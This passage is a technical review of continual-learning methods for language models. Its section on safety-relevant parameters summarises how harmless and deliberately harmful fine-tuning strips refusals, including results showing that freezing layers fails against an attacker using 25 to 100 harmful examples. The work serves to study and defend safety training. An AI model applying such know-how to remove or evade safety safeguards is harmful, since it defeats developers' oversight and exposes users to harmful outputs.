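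For a second test, Lin and colleagues split the Wikipedia pages behind 100 questions from SimpleQA, another factual benchmark, into 1,824 passages. The model trained on synthetic rewrites of one passage at a time. Sparse memory finetuning updated 10,000 slots per step because each passage contains more information than a single fact. This time full fine-tuning and LoRA learned as much as sparse memory finetuning, probably because the rewrites were more varied than the paraphrases, but both methods still forgot more.

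### How much the ranking and the comparison matter

The memory layer alone doesn't prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the model with memory, its loss on GSM8K solutions rose to 3.87, compared with about 1.5 for the control runs. Training every slot that the batch accessed taught the facts about as well as training the top 500 but caused more forgetting. Choosing 500 slots by their number of accesses, without comparing them to background text, also caused more forgetting. With only 50 slots, ranking by raw counts reduced learning too.

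The background text has to represent what the model should keep. Using TriviaQA itself as the background greatly increased forgetting because it didn't protect the slots used for other kinds of text. Slot accesses from NaturalQuestions worked about as well as those from web text.

Lin and colleagues also estimated how many slots hold a single fact by counting the slots that the model uses for every paraphrase of the fact and for the question about it. They typically found 100 to 500, but training far fewer could be enough. For the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, the paraphrases and the question shared 169 slots, but the model learned the answer when training changed only 25.

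To check that the result didn't depend on one choice of settings, they varied the learning rate for every method, the rank and scale of LoRA, and the number of slots from 25 to 1,000. They plotted performance on the new facts against performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. For a given amount of learning, sparse memory finetuning caused less forgetting than the other two methods across the range.

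Even so, the comparison varies the model as well as the training method. The memory model has a different architecture and began with better scores, although all the models had the same pretraining data. Sparse memory finetuning also used plain gradient descent (SGD), while the reported baselines used AdamW. When all methods used AdamW, sparse memory finetuning still forgot less, but the paper gives no figures for that comparison.

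The paper does report results for the baselines with SGD. The best LoRA run reached an F1 score of 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, a drop of about a third, compared with 71% in the headline result with AdamW. Full fine-tuning scored 0.65 on the new facts and 0.01 on NaturalQuestions. Sparse memory finetuning scored above 0.7 on the new facts. A good part of LoRA's forgetting in the headline result may therefore come from AdamW, although LoRA also learned less with SGD.

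### Adding memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with its memory layer in place, which most developers can't do. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (April 2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues tried adding memory after pretraining. They replaced the feed-forward networks in three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B with new memory layers, trained these on general conversations until the model recovered, and then trained selected slots on new facts.

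The paper compares TF-IDF with a score based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the batch's use of the slots and the background's. Each slot's divergence score is p · log(p/q), where p is its share of accesses in the batch and q its share in the background. When the model trained on TriviaQA, TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions better, while the divergence score gave more stable results on SimpleQA. Both learned faster than full fine-tuning, which also increased the loss on GSM8K. The paper doesn't test LoRA and reports its results only as curves. Its descriptions of the set-up are inconsistent about the amount of recovery data and the target task.

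A second paper from the same group, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, has firmer evidence. It trains the same model on 60,000 questions from medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), with several random seeds. WikiText perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

| | MedMCQA (%) | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
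|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Memory in place of feed-forward networks, divergence | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Memory beside them, divergence | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Memory beside them, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

Discarding the original networks did at least as much damage as LoRA, and the model learned very little. Keeping them and adding memory beside them preserved the old abilities. With TF-IDF, the model in this second design forgot and learned almost nothing. When training could also adjust how strongly the memory contributes to the output, the model gained 2.5 points but lost about one point on TriviaQA.

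The two rules can rank the same slots in opposite orders. Gupta and colleagues base the divergence score on the number of background accesses, not the number of batches. Suppose slot A from the earlier example makes up 0.0001% of all background accesses and slot B makes up 0.1%. Slot A scores 0.004 · log(4,000) = 0.033 and slot B scores 0.02 · log(20) = 0.060, so the divergence rule prefers slot B. This rule tends to update the slots a batch uses most, which would explain why it learns more here and sometimes forgets more.

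Memory with the divergence score gained 2.5 points on the medical questions, compared with 4.6 for LoRA. A fair comparison would need a LoRA run stopped at the same gain or trained at a lower learning rate, and the paper doesn't include one. The added memory also makes the model about 10% larger.

### Interference inside the memory

Both follow-ups used a model less than half the size of the original. Wu tested a related idea on a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and a built-in memory of another 51 billion. This memory is a table with no learned keys. A fixed formula maps each pair or triple of consecutive tokens to the rows the model reads. Wu trained all the rows that a task's training text uses, without ranking them by TF-IDF, so the experiment doesn't replicate sparse memory finetuning.

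The model learned to inflect words in seven languages in turn, from Northern Sami to Amharic. Wu compared training the memory with training one LoRA adapter throughout and with training a new adapter for each language and merging it into the weights. The table shows how far the model's final internal state moved, as a percentage of its original size, and how much the loss on the first six languages rose after the model had learned them:

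| | Change on mathematics | Change on code | Change on earlier languages | Rise in loss on earlier languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory rows | 26% | 15% | 39% | 0.305 |
| New adapter for each language, merged | 64% | 35% | 30% | 0.157 |
| One adapter | 97% | 39% | 38% | 0.300 |

Training the memory disturbed the model least on general text. The change in its internal state on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and hardly grew after that, because later updates largely cancelled earlier ones. A large change isn't necessarily harmful. With one adapter, the internal state on mathematics changed almost completely, yet the loss on mathematics fell by 0.10. The loss on code rose by 0.08.

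The methods ranked differently on the languages themselves. Memory forgot as much as a single adapter and about twice as much as merged adapters, and it learned the difficult languages less well. Each language had at least 51,000 memory rows and shared only 1,277 to 4,911 of them with earlier languages. Some of the shared rows probably belong to the instructions that surround every exercise. If so, the model would read them for every word in every language.

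The shared instructions could also make the results on general text look better than they would be in use. Wu gave the model the mathematics and code problems as plain text, without the chat format used in the language exercises. A real request would use the chat format, which might make the model read more of the changed rows. The comparison also comes from a single training run, and the adapters had far more trainable parameters than the memory rows.

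Wu still recommends writing new knowledge only into the memory, arguing that damage to the base model would build up over an unlimited series of updates, while better addressing and more capacity can fix interference between stored tasks. TF-IDF, as Lin and colleagues use it, doesn't solve this interference problem. Its background counts come from ordinary text and stay fixed during fine-tuning, so a slot that already holds a newly learned fact gets no extra protection when the model learns the next one.

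## Freezing safety-relevant parameters during later fine-tuning

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. If a customer then fine-tunes the model on medical questions or company documents, safety training is the earlier task and the customer's fine-tuning is the later one. The developer still has the safety data, so it can use them to score parameters for safety relevance before the customer's fine-tuning begins.

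### How harmless data weaken refusals

Even harmless data can make a model less safe during later fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat became less safe after training on Alpaca and Dolly, public datasets of ordinary instructions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures the effect with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Full fine-tuning on only 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised this rate from 0% to 59.6% in one safety-trained version of Llama 3 and from 0% to 85.7% in another. Two other skills declined much less.

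Models that comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning can still recognize them as harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested 138 fine-tuned models with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal states. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all of them, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning therefore seems to break the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

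This recognition may not come from safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that a similar probe worked nearly as well on base models with no safety training. Finding where a model represents harmfulness therefore doesn't establish which parameters make it refuse.

### Locating layers, neurons and weights

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Shen Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for whole layers that are important for safety. The method compares how the model's internal vectors change from layer to layer for malicious and normal queries. It then scales the parameters of candidate layers up or down and checks how this affects the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. The safety layers form a continuous band in the middle of the model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, they are layers 6 to 12, about 22% of the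 model's 32 layers. The paper's training method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes this band.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix. They call it a safety neuron if switching it off changes a layer's output by more than a set threshold for every harmful query in a collection. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching off safety neurons, about 0.5% of all neurons, raised the attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2% and lowered average accuracy on two general tests from 36.5% to 34.8%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised the attack success rate only to 6.0%.

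Neurons that help the model read any text could also pass this test. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, therefore score each unit's importance on both safety data (I_S) and general data (I_U). Each score is the variance of the unit's activation multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights. The units with the highest I_S − I_U matter mainly for safety. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the 1.3% of units with the highest difference raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66% and lowered general accuracy by about 1.3 points.

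Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, score individual weights:

Expected safety impact = |σᵢ · ∂S/∂θᵢ|.

S is the average safety of the model's answers to harmful requests, as graded by a second model. The standard deviation σᵢ, computed from the model's weights, estimates how far weight i is likely to move. Gradients can't pass through discrete tokens, so the method replaces each generated token with a weighted blend of possible tokens when computing the gradient. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B raised its attack success rate from 15.3% to 59.1%, compared with 15.6% when the noise was added to a random 1%.

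These methods identify small sets of parameters that can have a large effect on safety, but their locations only partly match across studies. Qi and colleagues find many of them in the middle layers of standard models and in the late layers of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Zhao and colleagues find that safety depends on neurons in roughly the first third to half of the layers. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), reproducing over 90% of the effect of safety training required copying the activations of a larger set, 3–6% of neurons, into a model without that training.

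### Results on harmless data

The table shows results for harmless training data. Harmfulness is the percentage of harmful answers, but each paper measures it differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method and model | Later task | Share frozen | Harmfulness before | After, comparison | After, method | Task accuracy, comparison and method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
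| Li and Kim, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 7.5% of units | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | – |
| Li and Kim, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dolly | 7.5% of units and the first 12 layers | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | – |
| RSN-Tune, Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | None during the later task | 0.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 26.5 and 26.2 |
| SPA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 90% of weights | 15.0 | 26.1 | 15.6 | 77.8 and 78.0 |

The comparison is ordinary fine-tuning, except in the last row, where it is a mask that freezes a random 90% of the weights.

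Li and Kim's mask prevented a bit less than half of the rise in harmfulness in Llama-2 and about a quarter in Llama-3. Freezing every unit that contributes to safety, about 72% of the units in Llama-2, lowered final harmfulness only from 10.6% to 9.0%. Li and Kim trained the masked models for twice as many epochs, so that the final training loss was no higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

RSN-Tune, the method of Zhao and colleagues, applies its mask before the customer's fine-tuning. It strengthens the model's refusals by training only the safety neurons that the model doesn't also rely on to process general text. The later fine-tuning can change any weight. Zhao and colleagues found a clear benefit in their own tests, but two later papers found little or none. When Qi and colleagues adapted RSN-Tune to train only 10% of the weights on GSM8K, harmfulness ended at 24.6%, close to the 26.1%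 with a random mask.

Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), by Qi and colleagues, has the strongest result of 2026. It trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety impact. Across three models and three tasks, the attack success rate on the HarmBench benchmark rose by at most 1.1 points, compared with 8.8 to 11.4 points when the trained weights were chosen at random. Task accuracy was about the same with both. The choice of weights therefore matters as well as their number. The experiments don't include full fine-tuning, so they don't show how much task accuracy SPA loses by training only a tenth of the weights.

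### Freezing directions instead of weights

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue against freezing individual weights because safety information is spread across many of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, collects each layer's inputs on safety data and finds the strongest directions among them. It then rewrites the weights in coordinates along these directions, scores the new coordinates by their gradients on safety data, and freezes the top 10%.

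Suppose a neuron has weights (3, 4) and safety data produce the input (0.6, 0.8), so the output is 5. If the second weight is frozen and training lowers the first to 2, the output falls to 4.4. In coordinates with one axis along the safety input and the other at right angles to it, the weights are 5 and 0. If the 5 is frozen and training changes the 0 to 1, the original weights become (2.2, 4.6). Both have changed, but the output on the safety input is still 0.6 · 2.2 + 0.8 · 4.6 = 5. InfLoRA uses the same principle when it restricts a new adapter to directions roughly at right angles to the old tasks' inputs.

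Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and averaged the attack success rate over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around refusals:

| | Attack success rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Mask on ordinary weights | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 | 39.0 |

The ordinary mask provides most of the benefit here, and the new coordinates lower accuracy by another 1.4 points while improving safety by 2.3 points. The new coordinates mattered more on another safety-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, where the attack success rate was 53.8% after full fine-tuning. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights reduced this to 34.0% and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4%, while WSR-Tune reached 14.7% with 10% frozen. Full fine-tuning did less damage to newer models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the attack success rate was 3.6% with full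 fine-tuning and 2.7% with WSR-Tune.

### How training gets around frozen parameters

Freezing safety parameters with a gradient mask alone can't guarantee that the model's outputs stay the same. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) describes how they can change in transformers. Frozen neurons usually read from the residual stream, an internal state that many other parts of the model also write to. If training changes those parts, the frozen neurons receive different inputs. Later layers can also learn to override the frozen neurons' outputs.

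LoRA is an extreme example because it freezes all of the original weights. When Li and Kim used it to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, 27.2% of the model's answers were highly harmful, compared with 18.8% after full fine-tuning.

Lee and colleagues tested freezing against an attacker who knows which layers are frozen. They trained six models on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which almost eliminated refusals. Then they ran the original and damaged models side by side and copied the original's internal state into the damaged model, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the state at around layers 15 to 17 restored many refusals, which suggested that protecting the layers up to that point might prevent the damage.

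Freezing layers 0 to 17 did not stop the attack, and the same 100 examples reduced Llama's refusal rate from at least 92% to at most 1%. The layer at which copying restored refusals moved up to layer 27 or 28, so the attack had succeeded by changing the unfrozen layers. Lee and colleagues froze layers in the other five models in the same way, and the attack still eliminated almost all refusals.

They also froze the bands of layers that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies in four models. Refusal rates still fell from above 92% to between 0% and 19%, which was no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. The original evaluation used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when the input contains a trigger, so the results don't contradict each other.

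On all six models in the main test, freezing did reduce the number of answers that a separate safety classifier rated unsafe, compared with the unrestricted attack. The share of answers that the classifier rated safe despite containing no explicit refusal rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. Counting only explicit refusals misses this difference.

Wei and colleagues had already found in 2024 that safety-relevant regions are sparse and that freezing them is not enough to stop deliberate fine-tuning.

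### Parameters that serve both safety and general ability

Freezing every parameter that contributes to safety would also restrict learning, because many of them also support general ability. In Li and Kim's analysis of Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 71% of units contributed to both safety and general ability, while only 1.3% contributed to safety alone. *NeuronTune* (2025) found 64 to 104 neurons in both its safety set and its general set, and the overlap grew as either set expanded.

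Zhao and colleagues met this limit with RSN-Tune, which they report couldn't bring harmfulness back to zero because too few safety neurons were separate from the general ones. Li and Kim tracked the units during fine-tuning on Dolly and found that more than half of those that had served only safety also took on a general role. Freezing these units can prevent such changes, but the new task may then need to use other units.

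SPA's results show that a model can learn a narrow task despite this overlap. A tenth of the weights was enough for GSM8K, medical questions and news classification. Teaching the model a new language or a large body of knowledge might require many more.

### Accidental damage and deliberate attacks

Defenders of freezing can reply that most customers aren't trying to remove refusals. At every training step, harmful examples reward changes that bypass the frozen parameters, but harmless data don't. Accidental erosion is therefore a different and easier problem, and the one that SPA and WSR-Tune address.

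Experiments by Lee and colleagues support this distinction. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, Llama-3.1-8B with its lower layers frozen still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned the intended task. When 15 were harmful, the refusal rate fell to 8–14%. On purely harmful data, freezing still worked with 10 examples but failed by 25. They conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but not against an attacker who chooses the proportion of harmful examples. It also works only if the provider runs the training, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the mask.

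*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* warns that attackers could search for entirely benign datasets that weaken a model's refusals as much as possible. Tests on ordinary tasks such as GSM8K don't show whether a mask would withstand data selected this way.

Replay is the main alternative to freezing for preventing accidental damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) compared several continual learning methods on three tasks and three model families, using both harmless and poisoned data. Dark experience replay (DER), which mixes in stored examples and the model's original outputs for them, performed best. Replay needs safety data, but SPA and WSR-Tune also need it to compute the scores that determine what to freeze. The usual objection to replay, that old data are unavailable, therefore matters little here, and a fair test of either mask would include DER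 with the same safety examples.

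## How the methods compare, and where forgetting is measured

The table compares the methods. Among the language-model methods, CPI-FT freezes a fixed core of weights, EPI freezes a changing set, and SPA freezes safety-relevant weights. "In total" means that storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

| Method | What it restricts | How it finds importance | Type of restriction | Task label at test time | Cost per task | Setting that trades stability for plasticity |
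|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Weights | Fisher information on the old task | Penalty, no mask | Only to choose an output layer | One scoring pass; two numbers per weight in total | Penalty strength λ |
| PackNet | Weights | Magnitude after training | Hard forward and gradient masks | Yes | About half as much training again; log₂(N) bits per weight in total for N tasks | Share pruned |
| HAT | Units | Gates learned with the weights | Nearly hard forward and gradient masks | Yes | One gate per unit | s_max and c |
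| SupSup | Weights of a fixed random network | Learned scores | Hard forward mask | Yes, or a guess from entropy | One bit per weight | None, since old masks never change |
| SPG | Weights | Gradients through the old output heads | Soft gradient mask | Only to choose an output head | One pass per old head; one number per weight in total | None |
| MIGU | Weights leading to each output | Output size in the current batch | Hard gradient mask | No | About 10% more training time | Share frozen |
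| FGGM | Weights leading to each output | Fisher information on the new task | Hard gradient mask | No | One scoring pass | Share frozen |
| CPI-FT | Weights | Size of change in a probe run | Hard gradient mask | No | One probe run | Share frozen |
| EPI | Weights | Running average of squared gradients | Hard mask on updates | No | One number per weight in total | Share frozen and time between masks |
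| O-LoRA | Adapter directions | None; it treats all old directions alike | Penalty on overlap | No | One adapter | Penalty strength λ |
| InfLoRA | Adapter directions | Inputs of the old tasks | Fixed directions | No | One pass and one adapter, later merged | How exactly it records old inputs |
| Sparse memory finetuning | Memory slots | TF-IDF against background text | Hard gradient mask; the lookup selects slots in the forward pass | No | Counting slots in each batch | Number of slots trained |
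| SPA | Weights | Effect on the safety of answers | Hard gradient mask | No | One scoring run on safety data | Share trained |

Of the methods compared here, only PackNet and SupSup can guarantee that the network's output on an old task stays exactly the same, and both need the right mask for that task. The gradient masks for language models don't provide this guarantee, but they let one network answer every request without a task label.

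The methods in the table can't all be ranked by their published scores, because they were tested in different settings. PackNet, HAT and SupSup were tested on image classification with task labels, and FGGM and EPI on text generation without them. EWC appears in most of the comparisons, but its accuracy varies too much between research groups for it to be a good common baseline. Two groups' EWC results on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with AlexNet differ by almost 14 points.

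### One score, two opposite uses

FGGM and EPI both rank weights by squared gradients computed on new data before or during training. FGGM then trains the top 30% and freezes the rest, while EPI freezes the top 1% and trains the rest. If both used the same ranking of individual weights, they would both train the 29% just below the top 1% and make opposite choices for the other 71%.

FGGM and EPI can both beat plain fine-tuning, but on different tasks. At its standard setting, FGGM scored higher than plain fine-tuning on general benchmarks that were not part of its training, but lower on the tasks it had just trained on. EPI scored higher than plain fine-tuning on its five training tasks, and Lin and colleagues, who developed it, tested only those five in their main comparison. Their fine-tuning baseline also trained on a mixture of all the tasks, whereas the baseline in *FGGM* learned its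 tasks in sequence.

The share of weights frozen also matters. Because Adam makes update sizes similar across weights, freezing any 70% of them prevents most of the change in the network, which alone could protect old abilities. Freezing 1% prevents almost none of it, so any benefit from EPI must come from which weights it freezes.

The two methods also depend on different readings of a squared gradient. The average squared gradient of a weight splits into two parts:

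average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g.

The first part is large when most examples push the weight the same way, so training on the new task tends to change it. The second is large when examples push it in different directions. At a minimum of the loss, the first part is zero, and the second links the Fisher information to curvature. FGGM's reason for training high-scoring weights fits the first part, and EPI's reason for freezing them fits the second.

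EPI relies on the variance of the gradients, but its procedure shrinks that variance. It squares the average gradient of a batch of 64 examples, and averaging over independent examples divides the variance by 64. Suppose every example gives weight A a gradient of 1, while half the examples give weight B a gradient of 4 and half give it −4. Scored example by example, A gets 1 and B gets 16. Scored in batches of 64, A still gets 1 but B gets only 16/64 = 0.25 on average. EPI would freeze A, the weight that the current task's gradients consistently push in one direction. That makes it harder to explain why EPI learns its tasks better than a fixed mask does, unless the freezing reduces overfitting.

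An experiment could test whether squared gradients on new data identify the weights that old tasks need, or mainly the weights that the new task would change. It would use one model, one sequence of tasks and one set of scores, and freeze the highest-scoring weights, the lowest-scoring weights or a random set, at shares of 1%, 50% and 70%. It would then repeat these runs with scores taken from old-task data. Each version would need its own search over learning rates, and would have to be tested on the new task, the earlier tasks and untrained abilities. If the scores identify what old tasks need, freezing the top 1% should preserve more than freezing a random 1% at the same level of learning. If they mainly identify what the new task would change, freezing the top-scoring weights should slow learning and preserve little more than a lower learning rate would.

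An earlier study by Jiang and colleagues found that a model learned far more from training the weights with the largest gradients than from training random weights or those with the smallest gradients. Another earlier study, by Sun and colleagues, found that a mask chosen by gradients led to more forgetting than a random one. Together, these results suggest that much of the learning and much of the forgetting happen in the same weights. If so, FGGM and EPI are at different points on the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, and neither has found weights that are safe to change.

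### Replay and a well-chosen learning rate

Replay is the obvious alternative when old data are available. With half the weights frozen, FGGM matched replay on general ability and scored two points lower on the trained tasks. In MIGU's tests on fifteen text tasks, replay improved LoRA about twice as much as MIGU did, and adding MIGU to replay gave little further improvement.

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduces storage by keeping a small number of old prompts without their answers. It has the latest version of the model answer these prompts, discards answers that score badly on the old task, and mixes the rest into training. The paper also describes ordinary replay as a strong baseline. The new method requires the old prompts and a way to score the answers, which someone who downloads a model may not have.

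Plain fine-tuning with better settings requires even less. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions, choose and call software tools, and answer US bar exam questions. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each task and measured nine older abilities, including programming, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. On the tool task, one combination scored 1.03 points lower than the best but retained 9.27 points more on the older abilities.

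On the chemistry task, choosing settings by the sum of gains on the new task and losses on old ones gave a gain of 34.6 points and a loss of 1.4. Choosing them by the new task alone added 2.2 points to the gain and 7.1 to the loss.

A mask needs to outperform plain fine-tuning with a learning rate tuned for retention, but the experiments with FGGM and EPI don't include this baseline. Both used a single learning rate of 0.00001 for plain fine-tuning and for the mask, so the mask may look good because it slows learning. Tuning the learning rate for retention requires tests of the old abilities, but so does choosing the share of weights to freeze.

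Other methods have more room to help on the bar examination. The best overall settings gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. With the loss limited to 3 points, plain fine-tuning gained only 7.3, while self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct one, gained 18.5. A mask that gained nearly as much under that limit without old data would have a real advantage over tuning, but Joshi and colleagues didn't test one.

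They also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that doesn't require testing on old tasks. They used three distance measures to track how far the weights moved, and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. Moving fewer weights, or moving them less, is therefore not a reliable sign that a method has prevented forgetting.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

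*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that some training isolates parameters without a mask. It compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over almost every weight matrix, and the same ones tended to change in different runs. When two runs used different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, against 37% expected by chance.

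Mukherjee and colleagues then used the pattern as a gradient mask, restarting from the original model and training only the weights that had changed in the full run. For two algorithms, 94.0% and 90.5% of all weights ended within 0.00001 of their values in the full run, and test scores were slightly higher. This isn't a usable isolation method, because the mask is known only after the full training run. But they suggested that changing so few weights could explain why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better.

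Later work traced most of the sparsity to rounding. The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant decimal digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values stay the same. Rounding erases any update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.0256 therefore needs an update of about 0.0001 to change, while a typical update at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003.

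Most training systems also keep a 32-bit copy of each weight, where small steps add up. In the example, about 33 steps in the same direction would change the 16-bit value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same pattern in a model with 30 billion parameters, where the sparsity appeared on conversion to 16 bits and not in the 32-bit update. Rounding thus acts as an unintended gradient mask that keeps large weights fixed longest, much as PackNet's magnitude rule does.

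Reinforcement learning moves the weights less than supervised fine-tuning does, even when the measurement allows for rounding. With a test designed for bfloat16, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. It is unclear whether leaving so many weights exactly unchanged protects what the network learned earlier.

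Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by repeating the training at 32-bit precision. The sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same. They concluded that forgetting follows the change in the model's behaviour, which they measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task. In a small image experiment, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The change in weights explained 34%, or 58% when they weighted it by Fisher information computed on the earlier task's inputs.

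The second figure matters for the methods in the table because it is essentially the quantity that EWC penalizes. It was a mediocre predictor of forgetting, even with old data available for the scores. This result comes from a three-layer network, though, and the divergence itself predicts forgetting less well in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it explained 71% of the variation there, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation.

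How much less reinforcement learning forgets than supervised fine-tuning is also unsettled. Both papers found a clear advantage, and Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings for each method. Joshi and colleagues then reran the training of Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, the case where *Retaining by Doing* had reported the most forgetting from supervised fine-tuning. With a different learning rate and batch size, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and lost essentially none of the older abilities. Reinforcement learning also learns from answers the model already produces with some probability, so it is a poor substitute for a mask when teaching the model facts it has never seen.

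### Three places to measure forgetting

All these comparisons judge a model mainly by the answers it gives. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, published in November 2026, asks where in the network the loss occurs. Kim and colleagues divide a model into a backbone, which turns text into an internal representation, and a head, which turns the representation into an answer. They calculate BWT and FWT from three kinds of score:

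- The trained head gives the accuracy of the model as a user would meet it.
- A probe is a new linear classifier trained on the frozen backbone's features. It measures what a fresh head could recover.
- The representation score uses no trained classifier. It groups the features into clusters, matches each cluster to a class, and counts how many examples land in the right one.

FWT here means the gain from training on a task, R(i, i) − R(i − 1, i).

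Across ten language models trained on sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks, the three scores differed widely. With plain fine-tuning, the trained heads of the generative models had an average BWT of −86.7 points. The probes had a BWT close to zero for most models and methods, and the representation scores fell in between. A head that has just learned ten new classes tends to predict one of them for every input, even when the features still distinguish the old classes.

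The probe can understate forgetting because it can compensate for features that have shifted or become harder to separate. The trained head distorts FWT and can also overstate forgetting. Before a task begins, the head has no meaningful output for the new classes, so FWT can exceed 80 points just because training creates one.

With the right mask, PackNet's BWT would be zero on all three measures, because the whole computation for the old task stays the same. The distinction between the measures matters for methods that use only a gradient mask. Kim and colleagues tested LoRA and prompt tuning, which trains only a set of input vectors, but they did not test any of the masks in the table.

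### Stability and plasticity in the representation

Kim and colleagues then correlated BWT with FWT across methods and datasets. For the representation, the correlation averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of ten models, five clustering algorithms and three ways of scoring clusters. For the trained head and the probe, the averages were −0.13 and −0.19, and some models had positive correlations. They conclude that the stability–plasticity dilemma persists inside the network even where the final accuracy does not show it.

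The formulas alone could produce much of this correlation. If x is the score before training on a task, y the score just after it and z the final score, then BWT is z − y and FWT is y − x. Raising y by five points therefore lowers BWT by five and raises FWT by five. If x, y and z vary independently with the same variance v, BWT and FWT have a covariance of −v and each has a variance of 2v, so their correlation is −0.5 although nothing links retention to learning. If y instead has a variance of 3v, the correlation is −3v/4v = −0.75, almost exactly the published average.

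In six of the paper's own runs with LoRA and prompt tuning, the correlation between BWT and FWT at the trained head was −0.998. New tasks started near zero at the head and old ones ended near zero, so both measures were roughly y with opposite signs. One run had a BWT of −86.06 and an FWT of 87.54, and another had −18.64 and 17.65.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the shared score, y, and state that a negative sign alone is uninformative. They argue in defence that the same formulas give mixed signs at the head and the probe. This isn't an adequate control, because the size of the effect of sharing y depends on how much y varies compared with x and z, which differs between the three kinds of score. They don't compare the correlation with the value expected by chance or use a partial correlation to remove the influence of y. They do add BWT and FWT, which cancels y, but only to study the effect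 of model size.

A simple control would compute backward transfer (BWT) from the odd-numbered tasks and forward transfer (FWT) from the even-numbered ones, so that the two measures share no scores. The existing runs, some with 15 tasks, should already contain the data for this.

The negative correlation also appears in all 25 variations of the clustering procedure tested on 27 further runs. It is −0.87 when, instead of clustering, each example is assigned to the class with the nearest average features. These checks make it unlikely that clustering causes the result, but they all use the same two formulas.

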